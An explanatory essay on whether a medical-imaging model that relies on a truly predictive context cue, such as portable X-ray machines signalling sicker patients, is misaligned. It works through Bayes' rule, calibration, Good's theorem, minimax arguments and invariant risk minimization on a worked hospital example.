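# When a shortcut is genuinely predictive: is relying on it a misalignment?

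## What a context cue is and why it can be truthful

Developers train machine-learning models to read medical images, such as X-rays, using many thousands of past cases. Each image has a label that records whether the patient had a disease, and developers adjust the model until its outputs closely match the labels. This training doesn't specify which part of an image the model should use, so the model will also tend to use anything besides the diseased organ that helps predict the label.

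The type of X-ray machine can be a context cue. Most people who need a chest X-ray can walk to the radiology department, which has a fixed machine. Staff bring a portable machine to patients who are too unstable to make the trip. *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) gives this explanation for the many portable scans in its data from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York. Pneumonia is more common among these sicker patients, so the use of a portable machine predicts pneumonia even though the machine is not part of the disease.

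The patient's position carries similar information. Radiographers normally send the beam through the chest from back to front, but they use the front-to-back view for patients too ill to stand. *Hierarchical Analysis of Visual COVID-19 Features from Chest Radiographs* (2021) describes use of this view as strongly correlated with being in intensive care. The front-to-back view also makes the heart look larger, so the two views are easy to tell apart, and *Optimising Chest X-Rays for Image Analysis by Identifying and Removing Confounding Factors* (2022) infers that a patient with a back-to-front picture is probably in better health. Sometimes the link comes more from hospital routine than from how ill patients are. During the COVID-19 pandemic, portable machines were easier to disinfect and staff could take them to the dedicated wards, so the people running Britain's national collection of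 chest images expected these machines to be used more often for patients who had the virus, according to *An overview of the National COVID-19 Chest Imaging Database*.

A *context cue* is a feature of how, where or with what device someone recorded a case, rather than a sign of the condition itself, such as a cloudy patch in the lung. It can become a *shortcut*, which is a feature that a model relies on, that predicts the label in training, and that the designers did not mean the model to use. The link between the portable scanner and pneumonia is real. A doctor who knew nothing else about a patient would be right to think pneumonia more likely on hearing that the X-ray came from a bedside machine. Much of the machine-learning literature treats shortcuts as faults more or less by definition, but a model that makes the same inference as the doctor may be reasoning correctly from the evidence.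 Or it may have learned a task that nobody wanted it to learn, which would be a misalignment, a mismatch between what a system does and what its designers want from it.

### Bayes' rule and two scanners

The arithmetic of such inferences comes from Bayes' rule, a theorem about how evidence changes a probability. In the notation now usual, the version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes’ Theorem* reads

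P(H | E) = [P(H) / P(E)] × P(E | H),

where H is a hypothesis (this patient has pneumonia) and E is some evidence (the X-ray shows a cloudy patch). Doctors often find it easier to work with odds. A probability of 40% is the same as odds of 4 to 6, and in odds the rule is a single multiplication:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio.

The prior odds, before anyone examines the individual case, come from the *base rate*, the share of a stated population that has the condition. The *likelihood ratio* is how many times more often a finding occurs in people with the condition than in people without it. *Likelihood ratios*, a guide for clinicians, explains that this number does not depend on how common the disease is, so one can use it with different base rates. The *posterior* is the probability of the condition after the rule combines the base rate and the findings.

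An imaginary hospital has 2,000 patients. A portable machine X-rayed 1,000 of them, of whom 40% have pneumonia. A fixed machine X-rayed the other 1,000, of whom 10% do. On both machines, a lung opacity (a cloudy patch) appears in 80% of patients with pneumonia and 10% of those without it, so an opacity has a likelihood ratio of 8. The absence of an opacity is evidence against pneumonia, with a likelihood ratio of 2 to 9, because it occurs in 20% of patients with pneumonia and 90% of those without it.

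For a portable patient with an opacity, odds of 4 to 6 become 32 to 6, a probability of 84%. For a fixed-scanner patient with an opacity, odds of 1 to 9 become 8 to 9, a probability of 47%. Counting the patients directly gives the same answers.

| Scanner | Opacity | Ill | Well | Probability of pneumonia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Portable | Yes | 320 | 60 | 84% |
| Portable | No | 80 | 540 | 13% |
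| Fixed | Yes | 80 | 90 | 47% |
| Fixed | No | 20 | 810 | 2% |
| Not used | Yes | 400 | 150 | 73% |
| Not used | No | 100 | 1,350 | 7% |

The last two rows are for a model that ignores the scanner. It starts every patient at the hospital-wide base rate of 25% and ends at 73% or 7%.

Bayes' rule applies to context cues in the same way as to signs of disease, so one can also leave the base rate at 25% for everybody and treat the scanner as another finding. The portable machine scanned 80% of the 500 ill patients and 40% of the 1,500 well ones, so a portable scan has a likelihood ratio of 2. This is much weaker evidence than an opacity, but multiplying it in gives exactly the posteriors in the table. The multiplication is this simple only because opacities are equally common among the ill on both machines, and equally common among the well.

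How much a finding changes the odds of disease is separate from how likely the disease is afterward. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Bayes' Theorem* illustrates this with a drug test in a population where 3% use heroin. A positive result raises the probability that a random person uses heroin to about 23%. The result is strong incremental evidence, but the total evidence for drug use is still weak. Opacities likewise multiply the odds of disease by 8 on either machine, but whether disease is then more likely than not depends on the patient's initial odds.

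Arguments about whether a model is good often rely on two measures. *Calibration* is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. If a model is well calibrated, about 73% of the patients to whom it gives a 73% chance of being ill are ill. The *AUC* is the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, with ties counting half. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1.0 is perfect. A model can do well on one measure and badly on the other, as Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) stress in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*.

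Both models are calibrated over the whole hospital, so calibration at that level doesn't distinguish them. The model that ignores the scanner predicts a 73% chance of disease for everyone with an opacity, and 73% of those people are ill. But its predictions don't match the true rates on each machine, which are 84% and 47%. Ordinary training pushes models towards matching these separate rates. Kina and Petersen (2026), in *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation*, draw on earlier results to argue that a model under no special constraint will calibrate itself to the disease rate of each group it can detect. They identify this process, which a statistician would call good calibration within groups, as the source of shortcut learning.

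The AUC is 0.85 without the scanner and 0.90 with it. The entire improvement comes from comparing patients on one type of machine with patients on the other. Among portable patients alone, and among fixed-scanner patients alone, both models have an AUC of 0.85, so the model that uses the scanner is no better at telling which of two portable patients has pneumonia.

### Ten fewer errors

Suppose the hospital wants a yes-or-no answer and flags every patient whose probability of illness is above 50%. The model that ignores the scanner flags all 550 people with an opacity. It raises 150 false alarms and misses 100 ill patients, for 250 errors in all. The model that uses the scanner flags only the 380 portable patients with an opacity. It raises 60 false alarms and misses 180 ill patients, for 240 errors.

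So the context cue improves accuracy by ten patients in 2,000. The gain comes entirely from the 170 fixed-scanner patients with an opacity, whose 47% chance of pneumonia falls just below the cut-off. By not flagging them, the model avoids 90 false alarms but misses 80 cases of pneumonia. It also misses the 20 fixed-scanner patients who had pneumonia but whose lungs looked clear, so it misses all 100 cases on that machine. Its yes-or-no answer for fixed-scanner patients is always no, whatever the image shows.

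That alarming result comes from correct probabilities. The problem is the *loss*, the rule that scores a model's mistakes. Counting errors treats a missed pneumonia and a false alarm as equally bad. Van Calster and colleagues write that the two are almost never equally bad in medicine, and that the cut-off should depend on how much worse one error is than the other. They give the example of ADNEX, which estimates whether an ovarian tumour is malignant. Clinicians often use it with a cut-off of 10%, which means accepting up to nine unnecessary advanced operations for each one performed on a cancer.

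The same reasoning applies at the imaginary hospital, where the right cut-off is 1/(1 + *w*) if a miss is *w* times as bad as a false alarm. Once *w* passes 9/8, the cut-off drops below 47% and the model with the scanner starts flagging fixed-scanner patients with opacities again. For every cut-off between 13% and 47%, the two models flag the same 550 people, so using the scanner as a cue changes no decisions. At 10%, the ADNEX figure, the cue matters again, but now it leads the model to flag more patients rather than fewer, including every portable patient, with or without an opacity. Misses fall from 100 to 20 and false alarms rise from 150 to 690. If each miss counts as nine false alarms, the total falls from the equivalent of 1,050 false alarms to 870, so using the cue gives a better result.

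A model with false probabilities can score higher on accuracy than one with correct probabilities. If the hospital sets its cut-off at 30%, the model with correct probabilities makes 250 errors, while a model that falsely reports 20% for fixed-scanner patients with an opacity makes 240. Van Calster and colleagues call a measure improper if correct probabilities can score worse on it than incorrect ones. They find classification accuracy improper at every clinically relevant cut-off except 50% and the prevalence.

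Developers usually train a model on log loss rather than by counting errors. Log loss penalises a model according to the logarithm of the probability it gave to the true outcome. Using the scanner as a cue cuts the average loss from 0.343 to 0.308, even before anyone chooses a cut-off. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) gives the example of boat photographs, where a blue background does not make something a boat but lowers the loss on test data as long as boats tend to appear against blue. Training therefore favours using the scanner from the start. Whether the model then neglects patients who can walk or flags all those who cannot depends on the relative weight of misses and false alarms, which someone has to specify. If the designers never wanted the two to count equally, an objective that counts them equally is a specification failure, because it rewards something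 other than what they want.

### Three meanings of "spurious"

People who object to the scanner usually call its correlation with pneumonia spurious. The word covers at least three situations with different consequences.

A correlation may be pure chance. Bell and Wang (2026), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, give the example of a link between the phase of the moon and air pollution that appears in one sample and vanishes in the next. A model that learned this link would be fitting noise. Chance cannot plausibly explain the scanner's link with pneumonia, because each machine had 1,000 patients and the disease rates were 40% and 10%.

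A correlation may also be real but non-causal, which is what statisticians normally mean by "spurious". The range of the tide correlates with the brightness of the night because the moon affects both. Changing the tide would not brighten the sky, but the relationship is still stable, and Bell and Wang remark that a model predicting tides from night-time brightness might do fairly well. On a common view, a relationship is causal if changing one thing changes the other. By that test the scanner does not cause pneumonia, since using a portable machine on a healthy person will not infect them. But removing the opacity from the image will not cure anybody either. Both the opacity and the bedside scan are largely consequences of illness, though they arise by different routes. Pneumonia clouds the lung through its effects on the body, and leads to a portable scan through a hospital's decisions about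 who stays in bed.

Hospitals can decide differently, so a correlation found at one may not hold at another, which is the remaining sense of "spurious". Ye, Zheng and colleagues (2024) explain in *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* that these correlations are called spurious because they tend to change when real-world data shift. A cue whose relation to the condition stays the same from place to place is a *stable cue*, and one whose relation changes is an *unstable cue*. The tide is a stable cue to the brightness of the night, even though it doesn't cause the brightness. The portable scanner is an unstable cue to pneumonia because it would lose its value at a hospital that used portable machines for everybody. Its link with pneumonia holds in the *training population*, the cases the model learned from, but may not hold in the *deployment population*, the cases on which people use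 the model.

Definitions of a shortcut differ on whether it must fail in this way. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under more challenging conditions. Its toy example is a network trained to tell stars from moons using pictures in which stars are always at the top right or bottom left and moons are always in the other two corners. The network learns the positions instead of the shapes, so it does very well on new pictures with the same arrangement but no better than guessing when the shapes are moved. The network could not have learned from the training data that shape was the intended feature, and Geirhos and colleagues concede that which solution counts as intended is "in the eye of the beholder". Their definition works well for this example. In the scanner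 case, however, it makes whether the model has learned a shortcut depend on which other hospital it is tested at. If every hospital sorted its patients in the same way, a model that relied on the scanner would not count as using a shortcut. This is a reason to define a shortcut by what the designers intended and leave open whether it fails.

*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) separates the input features relevant to the intended task from the rest, and it counts any correlation between the rest and the label as spurious, even a perfect one. Some of these correlations come from how someone gathered the data, as when every waterbird photograph in a collection happens to have the photographer's signature. Others exist in the world, such as the fact that waterbirds spend more time on water. If someone wants to sort birds by habitat, however, the water becomes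 the relevant feature and the plumage becomes the spurious one. Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues (2023) include this principle in their definition of a task in *Trustworthy Machine Learning*. In their view, humans always define the task, and it is never inherent in the data.

The scanner's correlation already exists in the world, or at least in the hospital, which makes it hard to handle. A scanner or hospital variable may track an accident of image processing, but it may also track how common the disease is, how severe it is, and who referred the patient. *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) warns that forcing a model to disregard such variables can remove a genuine shortcut, suppress legitimate information, or do both.

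### Four reasons for objecting to a correlation

"Spurious" may not name one property of the data, so Bell and Wang reviewed the machine-learning literature to find out what researchers mean by it. They searched Semantic Scholar for "spurious correlation", "spurious feature" and "shortcut", and kept the 713 papers that had at least one citation and a freely available text. From a random 200 they discarded irrelevant and poor-quality papers, which left 49, and they added 16 highly cited works from the bibliographies. They each read and coded these 65 papers independently, then compared notes and agreed on a list of categories. With a research assistant, they applied the list to the remaining 513 papers, of which 222 were relevant, for a final sample of 287.

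Only 12 of the 287 papers relied on the causal definition found in statistics textbooks. The others objected to correlations for four reasons, often citing more than one: generalisability in 126 papers (44%), relevance in 104 (36%), harm in 80 (28%) and human-likeness in 53 (18%). These figures describe how people who already see a correlation as a problem justify their objection. We can't infer from them how many researchers would object to the scanner, because someone who welcomed it as evidence would have little reason to use the word "spurious", which the search relied on.

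*Relevance* means that a model should use only correlations that bear on the task. Bell and Wang complain that hardly anyone says what "relevant" means. They describe a photograph from ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled images, in which an angler holds up a fish. The only label is "tench", so only the pixels of the fish count as relevant. If the available labels had included "angler", the person would have counted too. Whether the scanner is relevant depends on whether the task is to find pneumonia in the picture or to estimate the patient's risk of having it.

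*Generalisability* is the requirement that a correlation hold beyond the training data, but researchers rarely specify how far beyond. No correlation holds in every conceivable population, so a requirement without limits would make all of them spurious, including the opacity. Someone therefore has to specify which hospitals the correlation must hold in.

Another standard is *human-likeness*, under which a model should use the correlations that a person would use for the same job. Researchers object on this ground to image classifiers that identify an animal by the texture of its coat, because people go by its shape. Bell and Wang doubt that anyone knows enough about human perception to apply the standard strictly, and note that many medical systems aim to do better than people. The standard also may not count against the scanner, because doctors do take into account that a patient cannot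 get out of bed.

The objection from *harm* can apply to a correlation that is true and stable. Online abuse falls disproportionately on minority groups, so a mention of such a group predicts that a message is toxic. A filter that learns this will penalise innocent messages in which people mention the group or say they belong to it. The 100 missed patients on the fixed scanner are in a similar position, because they were ill but an accurate base rate counted against them.

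The same model can pass on one of these four grounds and fail on another. Researchers and philosophers have taken five main views of cues like the scanner, and they weigh the four grounds very differently depending on their view.

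## The view that every predictive cue should be used

On one view, the model's reliance on the scanner is not a misalignment. The bedside scan is evidence about the patient, and ignoring it would make the model's probabilities worse. People who hold this view would worry more about a model designed to ignore that evidence.

### Total evidence

The view draws on the "requirement of total evidence", a rule that the philosopher Rudolf Carnap stated under that name in 1950. Schurz (2025), in *The requirement of total evidence*, describes the rule as requiring anyone who estimates the probability of a hypothesis to condition it on all the relevant evidence they have. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Rudolf Carnap*, Carnap saw the rule as part of the methodology of induction, so it concerns how people should apply probabilities.

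Suppes (1966), in *Probabilistic Inference and the Concept of Total Evidence*, describes the kind of puzzle the rule is meant to solve. Jones is between 50 and 60 years old, and people of that age have a certain chance of living another fifteen years. He is also between 55 and 65, and people of that age have a lower chance. Both statements are true, but they suggest different probabilities for Jones. Carnap solves this by combining the two facts and using the figure for people between 55 and 60.

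The same puzzle arises in the imaginary hospital. Of all patients with an opacity, 73% have pneumonia. Of those with an opacity on a portable scan, 84% do. A patient with an opacity on a portable scan belongs to both groups, and under Carnap's rule the doctor should use 84%.

In 1957 the philosopher A. J. Ayer asked why we should prefer a probability based on more evidence. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) recounts his example of someone thinking of betting on a horse called Eclipse. They could work out its chances from the fact that the champion jockey will ride it, or from that fact and many others. Almost anyone would rather bet on the fuller information. Ayer was attacking the theory that probability is a logical relation between a hypothesis and some evidence. On that theory, both probabilities are correct relative to their own evidence, so the theory gives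 no reason to prefer one of them.

The statistician I. J. Good answered in a 1967 note, where he proved that looking at free evidence before making a choice never lowers the choice's *expected utility*, the average value of its possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. Frank Ramsey had already sketched a version of this result in an unpublished note in the 1920s, and L. J. Savage had published one in 1954. Torsell adds that the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson published two closely related arguments in 1931.

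### Good's proof

Let *u*(*a*, *h*) be the utility of action *a* if hypothesis *h* is true, and let *e* stand for what the cue shows. Define

g(a, e) = Σₕ P(h and e) × u(a, h).

This is the part of action *a*'s expected utility that comes from cases where the cue shows *e*. A person who decides without looking has to choose one action for all cases, and the best they can expect is

maxₐ Σₑ g(a, e).

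A person who looks first can choose the best action for each value of the cue, and can expect

Σₑ maxₐ g(a, e).

Someone who has seen the cue can still take the action they would have chosen without it. So for each value of the cue, the best action does at least as well as that one. Averaged over all the values, the expected payoff with the cue is therefore at least as high as the expected payoff without it. The two are equal if a single action is best whatever the cue shows.

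At the hospital, the two actions are to flag a patient or not. If every error is equally bad, the best action is the one that leads to the fewest errors.

| Patients | Errors if flagged | Errors if not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Opacity, portable | 60 | 320 |
| Opacity, fixed | 90 | 80 |
| No opacity, portable | 540 | 80 |
| No opacity, fixed | 810 | 20 |

A model that ignores the scanner has to treat the top two rows alike and the bottom two alike, so it makes at least 250 errors. A model that uses the scanner can choose the smaller number in every row, which gives 240 errors. The totals differ because the scanner changes the best action in the second row.

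Schurz emphasises that the theorem holds for every utility function, so it covers any relative weighting of misses and false alarms. It applies to forecasts as well as actions, because a scoring rule for forecasts is a utility function.

A cue can also be useful only in combination with another. Without the image, the best policy on both scanners is to flag nobody, because fewer than half of the patients on either scanner are ill. This policy makes 500 errors, and knowing which scanner was used doesn't reduce that number. A developer who tested the scanner cue alone at a 50% cut-off would conclude that it was useless, but it removes ten errors when the model also has the lung image.

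Good's proof is about gathering new evidence, whereas Carnap's rule is about using evidence one already has. Good answered that existing evidence is like a record, and consulting a record is also an observation, so the theorem applies if consulting it takes almost no effort. A network that reads X-rays already has this kind of evidence, since the image it receives contains the signs of which machine took it.

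### Doctors and clinical histories

Much of the view's appeal comes from medical practice. X-ray requests normally include some of the patient's symptoms and history, and radiologists use these when they judge the image, much as the model uses the scanner as a cue.

To test whether clinical information helps, researchers usually have the same radiologists read the same images twice, often months apart, once with the information and once without. Loy and Irwig (2004), in *Accuracy of Diagnostic Tests Read With and Without Clinical Information*, reviewed 16 articles with this design. Ten used real clinical information, and six used plausible information the researchers made up. The information improved accuracy overall and never significantly reduced it, though real information helped less than made-up information.

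Later reviews reached similar conclusions. Castillo, Steffens and colleagues (2020), in *The effect of clinical information on radiology reporting*, included 16 studies of accuracy, two of which found no change. They rated the studies' quality as only moderate, with a median score of 4 out of 9. Health Imaging's *What impact do clinical histories have on radiologists' diagnostic performance?* describes a review by Yapp and colleagues of 22 studies. Performance improved in 15, did not change significantly in six and got worse in one. The three reviews address nearly the same question using the same literature, so they should not count as independent confirmations.

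The benefit varies a good deal. In one experiment that Castillo and colleagues cover, eight readers' average AUC on 109 X-rays rose from 0.75 to 0.84 when they had the request and the patient's chart. In another, five readers did no better on 247 chest X-rays when they had the history. *Radiology reporting* describes a 1997 experiment by Tudor in which five experienced radiologists improved from 77% to 80%. Experience may reduce the benefit. *Value of Clinical Information on Radiology Reports in Oncological Imaging* found that experienced readers gained less than a trainee did, although only one trainee took part.

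Yapp and colleagues suggest a Bayesian explanation, in which the radiologist uses the history to estimate the probability of disease before looking at the image. The history would then be a close parallel to the scanner. But some of the results suggest that histories help mainly by showing radiologists where to look. In one experiment covered by Castillo and colleagues, seven readers looked for subtle fractures and dislocations in limbs. Their accuracy rose from 72% to 80% when they learned exactly where the symptoms were, instead of just something like "injured hand".

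Another experiment varied when readers received the patient's history. Nine readers examined 64 X-rays of children's chests and abdomens. Their AUC was 0.675 with no history, 0.745 when they got the history before seeing the image, and 0.693 when they got it afterwards, which was not significantly better than with no history. Bayes' rule gives the same posterior regardless of the order of the evidence. If the history worked by setting the base rate, it should therefore have helped about as much in either position, unless the readers were reluctant to revise a first opinion. The history may instead have helped by showing readers where to look, but knowing that a scan came from a portable machine does not tell anyone which part of the lung to examine. The experiments therefore give weaker support for using the scanner type as a cue than the number of positive results suggests.

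### What the theorem assumes

Good's theorem has four conditions that matter for the scanner. The decision-maker must know how the cue, the findings and the disease are statistically related. This knowledge must still be correct where the decision is made. The evidence must be free, and whoever updates on it must also make the decision. Each of the four rival views denies at least one of these conditions.

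The need for correct knowledge is easy to miss because the proof calculates expected utility from the decision-maker's own probabilities. Hosiasson gives two arguments. One shows that a bettor with more information wins at least as much if the bettor's probabilities match the actual frequencies. The other drops this assumption and shows only that the better-informed bettor *expects* to win at least as much. Someone with false beliefs about the scanner can therefore expect to gain from using it and still lose.

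Predictive cues can mislead human readers too. Castillo and colleagues describe a study of CT scans (detailed three-dimensional X-rays) in which five requests contained incorrect information. Knowing that information made the report less accurate in three of the five cases. In an older chest X-ray experiment, a patient history that hinted at the abnormality raised the detection rate from 38% to 84%, but all nine false positives were findings that the history had suggested.

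At the imaginary hospital, the probabilities are known because somebody has counted all 2,000 patients. People who would leave out unstable cues think that designers usually know only a range of ways in which a cue might relate to the disease. Peter Grünwald and Joseph Halpern have shown that ignoring information can be the better policy in that situation.

Even a careful count from one hospital may be wrong at another. Suppose a second hospital has the same mix of 2,000 patients but scans everyone on a fixed machine, however ill they are. The model that uses the scanner still gives a fixed-scanner patient with an opacity a 47% chance of pneumonia, so it flags nobody and misses all 500 cases. The model that ignores the scanner makes 250 errors, as before. Using the scanner therefore saves ten errors at the first hospital but adds 250 at the second. How often real cues fail this badly is an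 empirical question. In a comparison by Vivian Nastl and Moritz Hardt, models that used all the available features did better than models restricted to causal ones, even in new settings. People who would re-estimate the base rate accept the rest of Good's argument but would replace the old 10% for fixed-scanner patients with the second hospital's 25%.

The scanner information is already in the image, so using it requires no extra test. Suppes points out that statisticians sometimes leave out data because the full set is too unwieldy, but this is hardly a problem for one extra feature. Skyrms, in *The Value of Knowledge*, adds that making the observation must not change the thing observed. He uses an example from an Abbott and Costello film, in which Costello has to keep a match dry and lights it to make sure that it is. Recognising a portable scan meets this condition, since it does not change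 whether the patient has pneumonia.

In *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, Schwarz argues that the theorem's conclusion is false as Good stated it. Schurz replies that getting the information has a downside in one of the counterexamples, and that the others resemble Newcomb's problem. In that puzzle, someone has already predicted your choice, so your choice is evidence about your situation. Neither kind of case looks much like flagging an X-ray.

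There can also be a moral objection to using a predictive cue. Schurz discusses a factory hiring for a job that requires physical strength. Men are stronger on average, so an employer who takes sex into account will hire stronger people on average but will unfairly turn away some strong women. Schurz proposes testing strength directly, after which an applicant's sex adds no information. Similarly, information about the scanner helps only because an opacity is an imperfect sign of pneumonia. A model that could recognise the disease without error would be no more accurate with that information.

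Schurz accepts that accuracy and fairness trade off when no direct test is available, but doubts that ignoring information makes things fairer. Choosing applicants at random would usually lead to more cases in which a less competent person gets the job over a more competent one.

Those who say a group's rate is not evidence about one patient can reject this argument in two ways. They can say that judging a patient by the group's rate wrongs the patient, and that the calculation leaves this out. Or they can deny that the 10% rate among fixed-scanner patients gives a probability for this patient. Schurz thinks it does, and uses Good's proof to defend inferring the individual's probability from the group's rate.

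The remaining condition is that the same agent must update and decide. Skyrms notes that Good's decision-maker must be certain that they will update by Bayes' rule and then choose the best act. The theorem fails for a "compulsive loser" who updates correctly and then picks the worst option. In a hospital, the model updates but a doctor usually decides, and the doctor may already know that the patient could not walk to the X-ray room.

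*New methods give better estimates of changes in diagnostic accuracy* (2006) studied women with breast symptoms who had both a mammogram and an ultrasound scan. The AUC for ultrasound was 4.6% higher when readers could see the mammogram. The difference became much smaller when the researchers combined the mammogram result with both sets of ultrasound readings, as a doctor with access to both tests might do. Most of the apparent improvement had come from information that was available anyway. People who think that whether a shortcut is a misalignment depends on what the system was asked to do put great weight on this division of labour between the system and the doctor. In their view, if the model's job is to report what the lungs look like, taking the scanner into account is the doctor's job.

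### Wrong probabilities

People who would use every cue have a reply to the case of the second hospital. The patients there really did have their X-rays on a fixed machine, and the mistake was to give them a 10% base rate from another hospital. The location is evidence too, so the requirement of total evidence covers it. A reasoner who knew that this hospital used the fixed machine for everybody would give the scanner a likelihood ratio of 1. The reasoner would then assign a probability of 73% after seeing an opacity and make 250 errors, the same number as the model that ignores the scanner.

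Schurz treats prejudice similarly. An employer who falsely believes that sex predicts ability should leave sex out, because the requirement doesn't support using a correlation that isn't in the statistics. But Schurz does not take this as a reason to ignore correlations that the statistics do support.

The reply works for a reasoner who knows about the change. A trained network will keep using the old probabilities until someone updates it for the second hospital, so the hospital may have to choose for a time between a wrong number and no scanner information. Someone who holds this view can agree to leave the scanner information out during that time, but would still say that the hospital should count its own patients and then put it back in.

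## The view that unstable cues should be left out

Developers often don't know which hospitals will use their model, let alone how those hospitals allocate their scanners. On this view, that is enough reason to make the model ignore the scanner, even though the scanner predicts pneumonia in the training data. A model that relies on the scanner has partly learned one hospital's routines, and it will keep applying them in hospitals with different routines.

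Grünwald and Halpern (2004) make the clearest argument for ignoring unstable cues in *When Ignorance is Bliss*. In their example, a doctor who must decide whether a patient has flu or tuberculosis learns the patient's address. Tuberculosis may be more common in some parts of the city, but the doctor doesn't know how strong the link is, or whether there is one. Many doctors would ignore the address, and Grünwald and Halpern argue that this is often sensible, even though the address may be relevant.

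### The minimax result

Suppose the doctor knows the base rate of each disease but nothing about how addresses and diseases go together. Let 𝒫 be the set of all joint probability distributions that have the right base rates. A decision rule δ chooses a treatment for each address, and the loss L depends only on the disease and the treatment. The doctor judges each rule by its expected loss under whichever distribution in 𝒫 is worst for it. The *minimax* rule is the one whose worst case is least bad. If *a*\* is the best treatment given the base rates alone, the theorem is

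min_δ max_{P ∈ 𝒫} E_P[L(δ)] = E[L(a\*)].

No rule that uses the address can guarantee a lower expected loss than giving everyone *a*\*.

Giving everyone *a*\* has the same expected loss under every distribution in 𝒫, because the loss then depends only on the disease and the base rates are fixed. 𝒫 contains a distribution in which address and disease are unrelated. Under that distribution, no rule that uses the address can have a lower expected loss than *a*\*, so the worst-case expected loss of any other rule is at least as high.

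The same reasoning applies to the scanner. Suppose a developer knows that 400 of the 550 patients with an opacity are ill, as are 100 of the 1,450 without one, but doesn't know which machine scanned whom. A model that ignores the scanner and flags every patient with an opacity makes 250 errors, whichever machine was used for each patient. A model that flags only portable patients with an opacity could make anywhere from 100 to 650 errors. It makes 100 if, among patients with opacities, the portable machine scanned all the ill ones and none of the well ones, and 650 if it scanned all the well ones and none of the ill ones.

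### Dilation

The alternative of keeping the whole set 𝒫 and updating every distribution in it on the new information works badly. Suppose a doctor knows that 25% of patients have pneumonia but knows nothing about the machines. On hearing that a patient had a portable scan, the doctor must allow for distributions in which every patient with a portable scan has pneumonia and others in which none do. The probability that this patient has pneumonia, which was 25%, could now be anything from 0 to 100%. Hearing that the patient had a fixed scan would have the same effect.

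Statisticians call this *dilation*: an observation widens the range of probabilities instead of narrowing it. Dilation also leads to worse decisions. If a third of patients have a disease and all errors are equally bad, predicting "no disease" for everyone is wrong a third of the time. After dilation, the choice with the lowest worst-case error rate is to toss a coin, which is wrong half the time. Teddy Seidenfeld pointed out that someone who decides this way would pay not to see the cue.

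Grünwald and Halpern (2014), in *Making Decisions Using Sets of Probabilities*, explain the conflict by imagining an opponent who picks the distribution. If the opponent must pick before the cue appears, the doctor should ignore the cue. If the opponent can pick after seeing the cue, the doctor should toss the coin. A hospital usually settles its scanning routine before a given patient arrives, so the opponent who picks early seems to fit the scanner case better.

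### Three assumptions

The theorem assumes that the doctor assigns no probabilities to the distributions in 𝒫, that 𝒫 contains every distribution with the right base rates, and that the loss does not depend on the cue.

A doctor who does have probabilities for the distributions can average them into a single one, and then Good's theorem applies. Grünwald and Halpern accept this, but point out that many statisticians use a convenient default that doesn't express anyone's real beliefs, such as treating all distributions as equally likely. In one of their examples, the cue is in fact unrelated to the condition, and one kind of mistake is 1.4 times as bad as the other. After seeing four cases, someone who starts from the uniform default and updates correctly has an expected loss about 14% higher than someone who ignores the cue. The disadvantage disappears as cases accumulate.

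If the loss depends on the cue, ignoring the cue can stop being optimal. In another of their examples, the loss from a mistake doubles when cue and condition disagree, and ignoring the cue is then no longer optimal for base rates between one third and two thirds. The scanner might matter in a similar way, since a missed pneumonia could be more dangerous in a patient who walks home than in one who stays on a ward.

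The assumption that a trained model most clearly breaks is that 𝒫 contains every distribution. The training data show exactly how scanner and pneumonia are correlated at one hospital, but not how much the correlation varies elsewhere.

Grünwald and Halpern prove that, with such partial knowledge, ignoring the cue is still minimax optimal if, for every base rate the designers consider possible, they also consider it possible that the cue and the condition are independent. It is enough that some hospitals might assign scanners without regard to illness, even if the cue is never reversed. Updating on the cue is optimal, however, if the designers know only a separate range for the probability of the condition given each value of the cue, and every combination within those ranges is possible. For example, they might know that between 30% and 50% of portable-scanner patients have pneumonia and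 between 5% and 15% of fixed-scanner patients do.

So the theorem supports leaving the scanner out only if the designers can't rule out hospitals where it is uninformative. Much smaller changes can also remove the benefit. If 113 rather than 100 of the 500 ill patients at the first hospital had gone to the fixed machine, the saving of ten errors would have disappeared.

Another advantage of ignoring a cue is that the expected loss matches the actual loss, which Grünwald and Halpern call reliability. At the second hospital, where everyone has a fixed scan, the model that uses the scanner makes 500 errors, although its probabilities imply about 294. The model that ignores the scanner makes 250 errors, as its probabilities imply. This guarantee depends on the base rate staying the same.

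### How developers make a model ignore a cue

Developers have to change the data or the training objective to leave out the scanner information, because it is part of the image and can't be deleted like a column in a table.

*Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) introduced an influential early method of the same name, using the example of cows and camels. Most photographs of cows show green pasture, so a network can learn to recognise the grass and then fail on a cow standing on a beach. But if 80% of the cows in one country's photographs are on grass and 90% in another's, the difference shows that the link between cows and grass is unstable. Pooling and shuffling the photographs removes this evidence.

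The method therefore keeps the data in separate *environments*, such as hospitals. It looks for a representation Φ of the image and a classifier *w* that solve

minimise Σₑ Rₑ(w ∘ Φ), where w must also minimise Rₑ(w ∘ Φ) in every environment e.

Here Rₑ is the average loss in environment *e*. For the usual losses, the condition means that a given value of Φ must imply the same probability of disease everywhere. Because this problem is hard to solve directly, Arjovsky and colleagues train on

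Σₑ [ Rₑ(Φ) + λ ‖∇_w Rₑ(w·Φ)‖² ], with the gradient taken at w = 1.

The penalty is large if rescaling the model's output would quickly reduce the loss in some environment. λ sets the weight given to invariance relative to accuracy.

With the two imaginary hospitals as environments, the scanner fails the condition. A fixed-scanner patient with an opacity has a 47% chance of pneumonia at the first hospital and a 73% chance at the second. The opacity alone passes, because patients with an opacity have a 73% chance of pneumonia at both hospitals, but this is only because the hospitals have the same base rate. If 10% of the second hospital's patients had pneumonia, a patient there with an opacity would have a 47% chance, and the method would count the opacity as unstable too. This is a serious limitation in medicine, where base rates differ from place to place.

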